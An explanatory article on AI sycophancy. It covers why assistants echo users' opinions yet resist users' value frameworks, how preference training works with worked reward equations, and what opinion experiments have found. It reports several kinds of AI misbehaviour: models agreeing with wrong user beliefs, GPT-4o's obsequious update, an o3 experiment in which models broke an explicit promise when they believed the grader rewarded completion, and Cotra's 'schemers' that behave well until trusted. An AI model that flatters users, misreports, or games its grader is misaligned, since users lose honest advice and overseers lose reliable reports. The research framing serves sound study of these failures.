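# Why sycophantic language models echo user opinions yet resist user value frameworks

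## The two behaviours and how assistants are trained

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI assistants to agree with or flatter their users. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model (a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece) that a developer has trained to answer users helpfully in conversation. Studies since 2023 have found that assistants shift their answers toward opinions that users state. Several tests have also found that assistants keep their own priorities when a user asks them to rank values differently, which is unexpected if they simply go along with users.

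Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I value honesty above comfort," and then, "I think my business plan is excellent." The plan is for a café, and it forecasts a profit only because it leaves out staff wages. A model that echoes the user's opinion would reply that the plan is excellent. A model that applies the user's stated value would reply that the café loses money once wages are included, and that the user should not sign a lease yet. A model could also open with "Since you value honesty, I'll be direct" and then praise the plan, which mentions the user's value without applying it.

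### Opinions and value frameworks

"My plan is excellent" is an opinion that reveals the answer the user hopes to hear. *Sycophantic agreement* is a shift in the model's answer toward such an opinion when the user has given no new reason for it. If the user explains that the family will run the café without drawing wages, the model should revise its verdict, and that revision is not sycophantic.

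A *value framework* is a user's statement of which values should take priority when they conflict, such as "I value honesty above comfort." This statement doesn't say whether the plan is good, so the model has to work out what the priority implies. When nobody states a framework, a model still makes trade-offs between values, such as whether to soften the bad news about wages, and these trade-offs are its *default priorities*. *Value steering* is any attempt to make a model follow a given priority, through a prompt or by changing the activity inside the network.

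It is easy to overestimate how well steering works when a model already behaves as requested. A model that is frank by default will give a frank reply whether or not the user asks for one, so that reply is weak evidence that a request for "honesty above comfort" had any effect. For this model, "honesty above comfort" is a *matched target*, a requested value that agrees with the model's default. "Comfort above honesty" would be a *conflicting target* and a much better test. These labels are reversed for a model that flatters by default.

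A model shows *adoption of user values* when it uses the user's priorities to decide new cases, including cases where those priorities conflict with the user's own opinion. A single compliant reply is not enough. The café plan is one such case. Another would be a later request for help writing to an investor about a bad month, where a model that had adopted the user's values would put the loss in the opening line without a reminder. The definition covers only behaviour, so a model could meet it without caring about anything.

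### What researchers count as sycophancy

Outside AI, the word "sycophancy" implies a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects definitions from five popular dictionaries, and most describe someone who flatters the powerful to gain something. AI researchers can rarely observe a model's intent, so they have largely dropped the motive and define sycophancy by behaviour, though they have not agreed on which behaviour counts. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) and sorted them by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. The numbers below are counts of papers, and one paper can fall into several cells.

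| | Verifiable position (facts, logic) | Subjective position (opinions, values) | User's traits | User's emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Sycophantic agreement belongs in the "explicit" row, under the two kinds of position. The café example shows how little separates the categories. If the user hands over the plan without comment and the model calls it brilliant, the model is flattering the user's work, which Ye and colleagues classify under traits. If the user calls the plan brilliant first, the same sentence from the model is agreement with an opinion.

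A bigger limitation of the taxonomy is that it groups values with opinions. It would count a model as sycophantic for adopting the user's moral stance, just as it would for adopting the user's view of the plan. But in the café example a model can't do both, because adopting the user's value means rejecting their view of the plan. We can't ask why sycophantic models echo users' opinions yet resist their value frameworks unless we treat the two separately.

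Loose use of the word "sycophancy" also makes findings hard to compare. Ye and colleagues point to SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, and ELEPHANT, which tests for things like emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) distinguishes five ways of measuring the behaviour, from prompts that describe the user ("I am...") to asking "Are you sure?". It also notes that most studies involve no human judges, even though the word implies a bid for human approval.

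Experts also disagree with each other in how they rate model behaviours. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Atwell and colleagues, whose work the review describes, define sycophancy more strictly, as how much further a model moves toward the user's position than an ideally rational reasoner would on the same evidence. This makes "no new reason" more exact, but someone still has to decide how much evidence a bare opinion provides. A café owner's confidence might reflect real knowledge of the street, but it is poor evidence about wages that are missing from a spreadsheet.

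### From raw text to an assistant

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard training sequence, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

Training begins with **pretraining**, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an unrelated treaty on plant varieties.

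**Instruction tuning** trains the pretrained model to respond to requests. Developers show it requests paired with good responses and train it on the same prediction task, but only the response counts toward the training signal. A pretrained model asked for the capital of France may add more quiz questions, whereas a tuned model answers "Paris". The InstructGPT recipe used roughly 10,000 examples for this step, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million.

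Example responses work less well when a prompt has no single right response, such as a request for comments on a weak café plan. So developers collect **preference comparisons**, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version at the AI company Anthropic, where people chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies and were typically told to choose the more helpful and honest one. Raters can also be AI models working from written principles. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its own statement of principles directly in training, including to rank responses.

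The comparisons go into a **reward model**, a separate network that learns to predict which response raters will prefer. It is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores it gives to responses A and B on the same prompt. The usual assumption is that

$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

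and training adjusts the scores so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. Say the flattering reply about the café scores 2 and the frank reply scores 1. The reward model is then predicting that raters would pick flattery about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would yield the same prediction, because only the gap matters.

Nothing in this formula favours flattery. The score depends on the prompt as well as the response, so a reward model could in principle learn to score frankness higher specifically when the user has asked for it. It would learn this only if the comparisons included such conversations and raters judged them with the user's request in mind.

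Last comes **reinforcement learning**. The assistant generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In symbols, it looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this stage. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. With enough optimisation, an assistant can produce responses that score well but that people would not endorse.

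*Preference training* is the general term for adjusting a model toward responses that raters prefer. It does not always need a reward model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the model directly from raters' comparisons of responses.

Training recipes have also grown considerably since 2022. Lambert describes leading models going through many rounds of training, with a rising share of the computing power used for tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. A program could perhaps catch the missing wages, but for questions such as how gently to mention them, developers still depend on somebody's judgement of which reply is better.

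### System prompts and user messages

A deployed assistant receives text from more than one source. The *system prompt* comes before the conversation and contains instructions that the user normally does not see. In Lambert's example, it tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. A *user message* is whatever the person types. Software joins the two into one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each part begins and which source it came from.

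The business that builds a product on the model usually writes the system prompt, and the model's developer may want it to give that business more weight than the user. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it intends its Claude models to behave, gives businesses more weight and lets them restrict what users can change. But it also lists very blunt feedback among the behaviours that users can switch on themselves. The café owner is therefore asking for something that Anthropic says it wants the model to provide. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) similarly expects its models to follow user and developer instructions, except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

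A researcher can put "honesty above comfort" in the system prompt or a user message. Putting it in the system prompt tests how the model treats an instruction from a business, which may be a poor guide to how it treats a remark from a user.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

Raters need criteria for deciding which response is better. Askell and colleagues proposed that assistants should be *helpful, honest and harmless*, which became a common shorthand for the aims of assistant training. A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task and redirects a request that rests on a mistake. An honest assistant gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids causing offence, declines to assist with dangerous acts and takes care with consequential advice.

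Askell and colleagues warned from the start that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are ambiguous criteria and that good behaviour involves compromise between them. The café plan requires such a compromise. Pointing out the wages is honest, and it helps someone about to sign a lease, but a rater who is skimming may still find the warm reply more helpful and the frank one slightly unkind. The criteria have no fixed weights, so thousands of individual ratings end up setting them, and a model's default priorities come partly from those ratings.

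Developers now try to set some of an assistant's priorities themselves. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, ranks ethical conduct, including honesty, above helpfulness and states that helpfulness does not mean pleasing the user.

### The puzzle

Both behaviours can be measured against a model's reply about the café plan when the user has said nothing about the plan's quality or about values. One comparison adds the user's opinion and measures how far the reply shifts toward "excellent". The other leaves out the opinion, adds a value framework that conflicts with the model's defaults, and measures how far the reply shifts toward what the framework implies. In several tests, replies have shifted readily toward opinions and much less toward frameworks, although the user gave no argument for either. General obedience would produce shifts in both cases and general stubbornness in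 neither, so neither explains this pattern. A model that had really adopted "honesty above comfort" would also have stopped echoing the opinion.

Possible explanations include training that rewards approval, imitation of human text, inability to work out what a value implies, deliberate design by developers, and the way the tests are built. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. This view concerns agreement and flattery, and it leaves open why models resist users' value frameworks.

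Of the two behaviours, resistance to value frameworks is the contested one. In some experiments from 2026, recent models were easy to steer toward a value named in the prompt, so the resistance may be confined to certain models, or to targets that conflict with a model's default behaviour. Its size is hard to state in any case, because the model can read the answer the user wants directly from an opinion but has to derive it from a framework, and there is no obvious way to compare a shift on one kind of test with a shift on the other.

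## How rewarding approval could produce both behaviours

According to the approval explanation, assistants both echo opinions and resist value frameworks because preference training rewarded responses that raters approved of. A rater can quickly see whether a reply agrees with the user, so agreement is an easy way to win approval. It is harder to see whether a reply follows the user's value framework, and most conversations probably contain no framework. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to agree with opinions and to show general good manners, but it would get little practice in setting those manners aside when a user asks.

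### What raters can see

A rater might see two replies to the café owner who calls the plan excellent, one praising the plan and the other pointing out the missing wages. The rater can see which reply agrees with the owner without knowing anything about cafés, but has to check the spreadsheet to judge which is right. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest two reasons a rater might choose the praise. It may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doubts the plan, or the rater may have made the same mistake as the owner and be rewarding their own opinion. If raters often share the user's mistake, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, though Shapira and colleagues only conjecture this.

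Now suppose the owner also wrote, "I value honesty above comfort." To reward the right reply, a rater has to notice the sentence, work out what it implies for this plan and check both replies against it. The approval explanation assumes that raters rarely do this and rarely have reason to. Both assumptions are plausible but uncertain. Users who rate their own conversations know when an assistant has ignored a request, so their ratings could strengthen the reward for following frameworks as well as the reward for agreement.

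Training reinforces general priorities far more often than user-specific ones, because nearly every comparison gives raters a chance to prefer the clearer or kinder reply. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, argues that widely applicable heuristics receive more updates than narrow ones. *Physics of RL* formalises a similar intuition, assuming that what a model learns in one training environment carries over to others. Softening bad news can win approval in complaint letters, medical questions and café plans, whereas adding the exception "unless the user has ranked honesty above comfort" helps only in the few conversations that contain such a ranking.

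*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) complicates the claim about visible agreement. It examined preference data that made a model more sycophantic, even though the preferred responses agreed with the user 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. The model therefore could not have learned sycophancy simply from seeing agreement preferred. Whatever signal it learned from was spread thinly across many examples. If that is common, approval may reward agreement through cues that no rater would recognise as agreement.

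### A reward with three parts

A small model makes the argument precise enough to test. Suppose the reward model scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + a\,m_o(x,y) + v\,m_v(x,y)$$

- $q$ is general quality, meaning everything raters reward regardless of the user's opinions or values. It includes accuracy and clarity, and also default priorities such as gentleness.
- $m_o$ is 1 if the response matches an opinion stated in the prompt, and 0 otherwise.
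- $m_v$ is 1 if the response follows a value framework stated in the prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- $a$ and $v$ are the number of points the reward model adds for each kind of match.

The approval explanation amounts to the claim that $a$ is large, $v$ is small, and $q$ contains strong default priorities.

Reinforcement learning weighs this reward against the $\beta$ penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy $\pi$ (the model's probabilities over responses) has a known form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Fix the prompt, add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and differentiate with respect to the probability of each response. Setting the result to zero gives

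$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and rearranging gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The trained policy is thus the starting policy with every response reweighted by an exponential of its reward. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to the 2000s and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Real training only approximates the formula, because the network has limited capacity and the algorithm stops before reaching the optimum.

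For a choice between two responses A and B, everything reduces to one line:

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log-odds of A over B. Zero means A and B are equally likely, and other values convert to probabilities by the same formula that relates score gaps to raters' choices.

### Working the numbers

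Each case below uses $\beta = 1$, $a = 1.5$, $v = 0.4$ and a starting policy that gives the two responses equal probability.

In the opinion test, the assistant can call the plan excellent or unprofitable, and general quality favours neither verdict. The owner's opinion adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "excellent", so the assistant agrees 82% of the time.

In the value test, the owner gives no opinion. The two possible replies are a frank one that opens with the missing wages and a gentle one that mentions them only in the last paragraph. Raters generally like gentleness, so the gentle reply has a *default advantage* (its lead in log-odds before the user asks for anything) of 1.5. Here "honesty above comfort" is a conflicting target and "comfort above honesty" is a matched one.

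| Test | From the default | From the user's words | Log-odds of the wanted reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion stated | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Frank reply, no request | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Frank reply, honesty requested (conflicting) | −1.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Gentle reply, no request | +1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Gentle reply, comfort requested (matched) | +1.5 | +0.4 | 1.9 | 87% |

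The assistant followed the matched value 87% of the time, but the request raised that rate by only five percentage points. The conflicting request raised the rate at which the assistant followed the conflicting value by seven points, and the assistant still did not follow it three times out of four.

The owner might call the plan excellent and also ask for honesty above comfort. If general quality again favours neither verdict, the opinion adds 1.5 to the log-odds of praise and the framework subtracts 0.4. The assistant then praises the plan 75% of the time, compared with 82% when the owner states no framework.

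Raters don't need extreme preferences to produce both behaviours. Under the formula that links scores to raters' choices, $a = 1.5$ means that raters pick the agreeing response 82% of the time when all else is equal, and $v = 0.4$ means that they pick the framework-following response 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and an even start, the trained assistant reproduces those splits. If the developer halves $\beta$, which doubles the pressure to score well, the assistant agrees with opinions 95% of the time and follows the conflicting value only 10% of the time. Value-following falls because the pressure amplifies the default advantage much more than it amplifies $v$.

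These numbers are illustrative and are not evidence about real assistants. With $v = 3$, the same equation predicts that the assistant follows the conflicting value 82% of the time, so it can describe an easily steered model as well as a resistant one. Raw rates can also mislead. If $a$ and $v$ were both 1.5, the assistant would agree with opinions 82% of the time but follow the conflicting value only 50% of the time, even though it gave them equal weight. To support the explanation, researchers would need to measure $a$ and $v$ separately, with the default advantage removed.

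Researchers can already make that separation for suggested answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 open models on multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". It measures the lead, which is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. An answer can flip to the suggested option only when the push is at least as large as the lead. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so models changed their answers less often without giving the user's claim any less weight. If training strengthens default trade-offs between values in the same way, an assistant could look resistant to user frameworks because its default advantage had grown, regardless of any change in $v$.

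### How optimisation amplifies a bias

The worked example had only two responses. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) For any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, let $g$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Training changes the rate of that behaviour by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

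where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting policy's responses. So agreement rises when agreeing responses are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly. Under weak optimisation the condition is simpler still, and agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Strong optimisation is less predictable, because a handful of agreeing responses with exceptionally high scores can outweigh a lower average.

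How much agreement rises also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If half of its responses agreed, $a = 1.5$ raises the rate to 82%. If only 1% agreed, because the model is confident of the facts, the same reward raises the rate to about 4%. This would make sycophancy worst on questions where the model was undecided before training.

In this analysis, optimisation amplifies a preference in the reward but doesn't create one, so the preference has to come from the raters' comparisons. Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can teach the reward model to favour agreement. Whether they do depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response, which can be negative even when that response wins most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 2% of the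 time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward slightly favours correction.

The same reasoning applies to $v$, though Shapira and colleagues do not discuss value frameworks. If the comparisons contain no pairs that differ in whether they follow a stated framework, $v$ can move away from zero only through what the reward model generalises from ordinary instructions. That generalisation could be substantial, since "put honesty above comfort" is itself an instruction and raters reward following instructions.

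The value of $a$ is not always positive either. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. When they sampled several responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more responses made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the rest. Using a single $a$ for all conversations is therefore a simplification, and on factual questions the reward may favour correction more often than not.

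*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a related result by splitting the reward into a part that tracks what people would really accept and a spurious part that happens to be rewarded in the preference data. It shows that optimisation amplifies the spurious part too. In one example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

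Something like an increase in $a$ happened at OpenAI in April 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said the new signal had weakened other reward models that had been limiting sycophancy. The episode supports the part of the explanation about agreement but provides no evidence about $v$.

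### Aiming at approval and being shaped by it

A model trained on approval doesn't necessarily have approval as its goal. The equation describes which responses become more likely, and at least two kinds of model could fit it. One works out what its raters would like and does that. The other has habits, such as agreeing and softening its answers, that remain because raters scored them well.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed deliberately building an agent that seeks approval. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent chooses whichever action its human operator would consider good "upon reflection". That condition excludes much of what makes approval dangerous in assistant training. A rater who skims may like the warm reply about the café, but the owner, after an afternoon thinking about wages and a lease, would presumably approve of the frank one, especially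 having asked for honesty. Christiano's agent would therefore follow the owner's framework. The approval explanation concerns quick judgements, often by people other than the user.

Ajeya Cotra, in a guest post on the blog Cold Takes, is more worried about what rewarding approval might produce. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or "schemers", who have their own plans and behave well until they have the job. All three can do well in the interview because the child is a poor judge. Cotra argues that training similarly rewards models for their outward behaviour, so it could produce any of the three.

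Cotra's "sycophant" is narrower than the behaviour AI researchers measure, because it single-mindedly pursues approval. In one of her examples, a financial adviser model puts clients into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful. An assistant may call a bad café plan excellent without having approval as its aim. Cotra reports that optimists about alignment often expect models to act largely out of habit, and that some of them find her analogy too anthropomorphic.

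Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defends a version of the habit view. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that training strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded behaviour, without making the agent value reward itself. The discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. *The behavioral selection model* allows for both outcomes, because a collection of habits, each active in its own context, can earn as much reward in training as a model that pursues reward directly. The two behave differently in unfamiliar situations, where the habits may not fit.

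To tell them apart, researchers can change what a model believes about its raters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this by fine-tuning copies of training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader (the automated process that scores outputs) rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The models then got a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

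So training can produce a model that acts on beliefs about its grader, and in this run the tendency grew as training continued. However, the run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and the evidence comes from coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on simple heuristics about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training environments.

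A user who writes "I value honesty above comfort" has told the assistant how to win their approval, so a capable model seeking that user's approval would reply frankly. A model that replies gently instead is either acting from habit or seeking the approval of some other judge, such as the typical rater from its training. Rewarding approval could produce both behaviours through habit alone, but a version of the o3 experiment could test which is happening. It would fine-tune an assistant on documents which say that raters check every reply against the user's stated values. A model seeking raters' approval should then start following value frameworks at once, whereas a model acting from habit should change little.

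### Four other explanations

The imitation explanation attributes both behaviours to the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead of the reward. People often agree with each other in writing, and a model trained on their text may do the same. Its default priorities would come from that text too. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could work. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the model would already have learned to simulate an eager-to-please helper during pretraining. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Persona selection model*, leaves open whether later training also gives models goals beyond those of the character.

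There is good evidence that much sycophancy predates preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families at each training stage on three sycophancy benchmarks. After instruction tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a benchmark where users describe themselves and their views before asking a question, SmolLM3 sided with the user 71% of the time after pretraining and 92% after instruction tuning, and preference training left that figure unchanged. Tülu 3 rose from 72% to 85% after instruction tuning and to 92% after preference training.

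This is a serious problem for a simple version of the approval explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Much of the instruction-tuning data came from frontier models that had themselves gone through preference training, so the small models may have learned indirectly from what other raters approved of. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. Different sycophantic behaviours may also have different origins. Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Pretrained models mostly didn't give up a correct answer when the user said "I don't think that's right", but every later checkpoint measured did so more than its pretrained original. In the Tülu 3 family, this behaviour was strongest after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced it.

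A model might also fail to follow a framework because it cannot work out what the framework implies, which is the ability explanation. "Honesty above comfort" is easy to apply to missing wages, but "loyalty above fairness" is harder to apply to a dispute between business partners. The results could look much like those the approval explanation predicts, with the failure showing when the target conflicts but not when it matches. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher can show the model both replies and ask which one follows the framework. If it answers correctly but still writes the other reply, the failure isn't due to a lack of ability. The ability explanation also predicts that more capable models should do better, which would fit some 2026 experiments that found recent models easy to steer.

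The design explanation is that developers deliberately train models to resist, because they want some priorities to hold whatever the user says. They can do this without relying on raters. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model* describes two such methods. Anthropic has models generate their own fine-tuning data and trains them on documents about themselves, while OpenAI teaches models the text of its behaviour rules. If this is the cause, resistance should follow the developer's rules closely. An assistant might refuse to put comfort so far above honesty that it lies about the wages, yet readily switch to blunt feedback, which Anthropic's constitution says users may request. Design can explain at most the resistance, since developers say they are trying to remove sycophantic agreement.

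The measurement explanation is that the contrast comes from the tests, because a stated opinion includes the answer the user wants and a stated framework does not. Yao and colleagues found that, on one large question set, the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which does not endorse B, had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. Part of what opinion tests record as agreement may therefore be a response to seeing the answer mentioned. A fairer comparison would have the owner say, "Since I value honesty above comfort, I expect you to tell me that the plan loses money." If assistants complied with that as readily as they agree with opinions, much of the asymmetry would be due to wording.

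### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be true. Imitation could set the initial probability of each behaviour and rewarding approval could amplify it, while developers deliberately protect a few priorities. Their predictions still differ. The table below assumes an assistant that is gentle by default. In the café column, the owner calls the plan excellent and asks for honesty above comfort. "Retraining" means further training on comparisons in which users state value frameworks and raters judge the replies by those frameworks.

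| Explanation | Café plan | Matched target | Conflicting target | Retraining on stated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Praises the plan, perhaps after mentioning honesty | High compliance, mostly from the default | Small shift, because $v$ is small | Large gain that extends to values outside the new data, because $v$ rises |
| Imitation | Praises the plan, and did so before any preference training | High compliance, because human text favours the same reply | Small shift, larger for priorities that are common in human text | Gain, but example replies work about as well as raters' comparisons |
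| Ability | Gives the frank verdict if it can connect honesty with the wages | High compliance even without understanding | Fails on hard cases and succeeds once someone spells out the implication | Gain only where the training teaches the missing reasoning |
| Design | Gives the frank verdict, because the rules allow blunt feedback; any praise needs another cause | High compliance unless the request breaks a rule | Resists only where the rules protect the default | Gain for unprotected priorities, little for protected ones |
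| Measurement | Praises the plan, because "excellent" names an answer and "honesty" does not | High compliance, with a small shift unless the request names the reply | Shifts as much as for an opinion once the request names the reply | Little gain beyond what rewording the request achieves |

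## Experiments in which users state their opinions

To test whether assistants move toward the opinions users state, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a stated opinion and compare the answers. The simplest measure is how often the answer changes to match the user's view. The change in the log-odds of the user's preferred answer is a more sensitive measure, because it detects a shift even when the final answer stays the same.

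If the starting policy ignored users' opinions, that change in log-odds would equal $a/\beta$ from the worked example. But pretrained models already give some weight to claims in a prompt, so these experiments measure the size of the shift but don't identify which stage of training produced it.

### Questions with and without a right answer

On a factual question, researchers can show that agreement was a mistake. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly in both option orders, then counts how many of those answers flip after at least one wrong opinion from the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that in factual tests, statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led seven model families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

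Political and moral questions usually have no agreed correct answer, and a model that agrees with a user who wants a higher minimum wage may take that position whatever the user thinks. Researchers can show that a model is inconsistent, however, by having users state opposite opinions on the same question. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, did this for 25 topics with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model agreed 90% of the time with users who said that books are better than films and disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse, so it was apparently favouring books rather than echoing the user. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average. Buchan's prompt cast the model as a friend having a casual conversation, so some of this agreement may be small talk.

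Perez and colleagues created an early and influential version of the opinion test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Each prompt contains a user profile that expresses a view, followed by a multiple-choice question about philosophy, language-processing research or US politics. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. Researchers still use these questions, and *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses 300 on each topic. Its political sample has 159 liberal and 141 conservative profiles, so a model that always gave the liberal answer would match the user's view 53% of the time without being sycophantic.

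### Who the user is and what the user thinks

Profiles like those in the 2022 test combine the user's background with the user's opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They wrote 450 US policy dilemmas, each with a short invented news item that gave evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-paid workers earn 20% more per hour, and 12% of small businesses report moving to neighbouring areas. Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: alone, with a description of the user's political group, with a first-person opinion, and with both. Three judge models scored every comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

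Fu and colleagues measured susceptibility as the gap between a model's average shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users. For stated opinions, the gap was 10.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. Kimi-K2.5 had a gap of −5.2, meaning that it leaned left when the user argued for the right and vice versa. The order was nearly reversed for group descriptions, with a gap of 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 and only 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Thirteen models are too few to settle the exact ranking, but a test that used only stated opinions would not have shown how far Kimi-K2.5 adapts to users.

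This result bears on the measurement explanation, according to which opinions move models because they state the wanted answer. A group description usually doesn't state an answer, so the model has to work out what such a person probably thinks. All 13 models did so and shifted accordingly, in some cases by as much as 9 points. Models can therefore infer a position from indirect information about a user and move toward it. Some of the descriptions contained strong hints, though. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" includes their preference for military strength over diplomacy, which all but states the answer to a question about military spending.

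Inferring what a group thinks is also different from adopting a user's values. Fu and colleagues included users whose opinions clashed with their group's. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. A model trying to apply this user's own priorities would presumably have given more weight to what the user wrote than to the group's average views.

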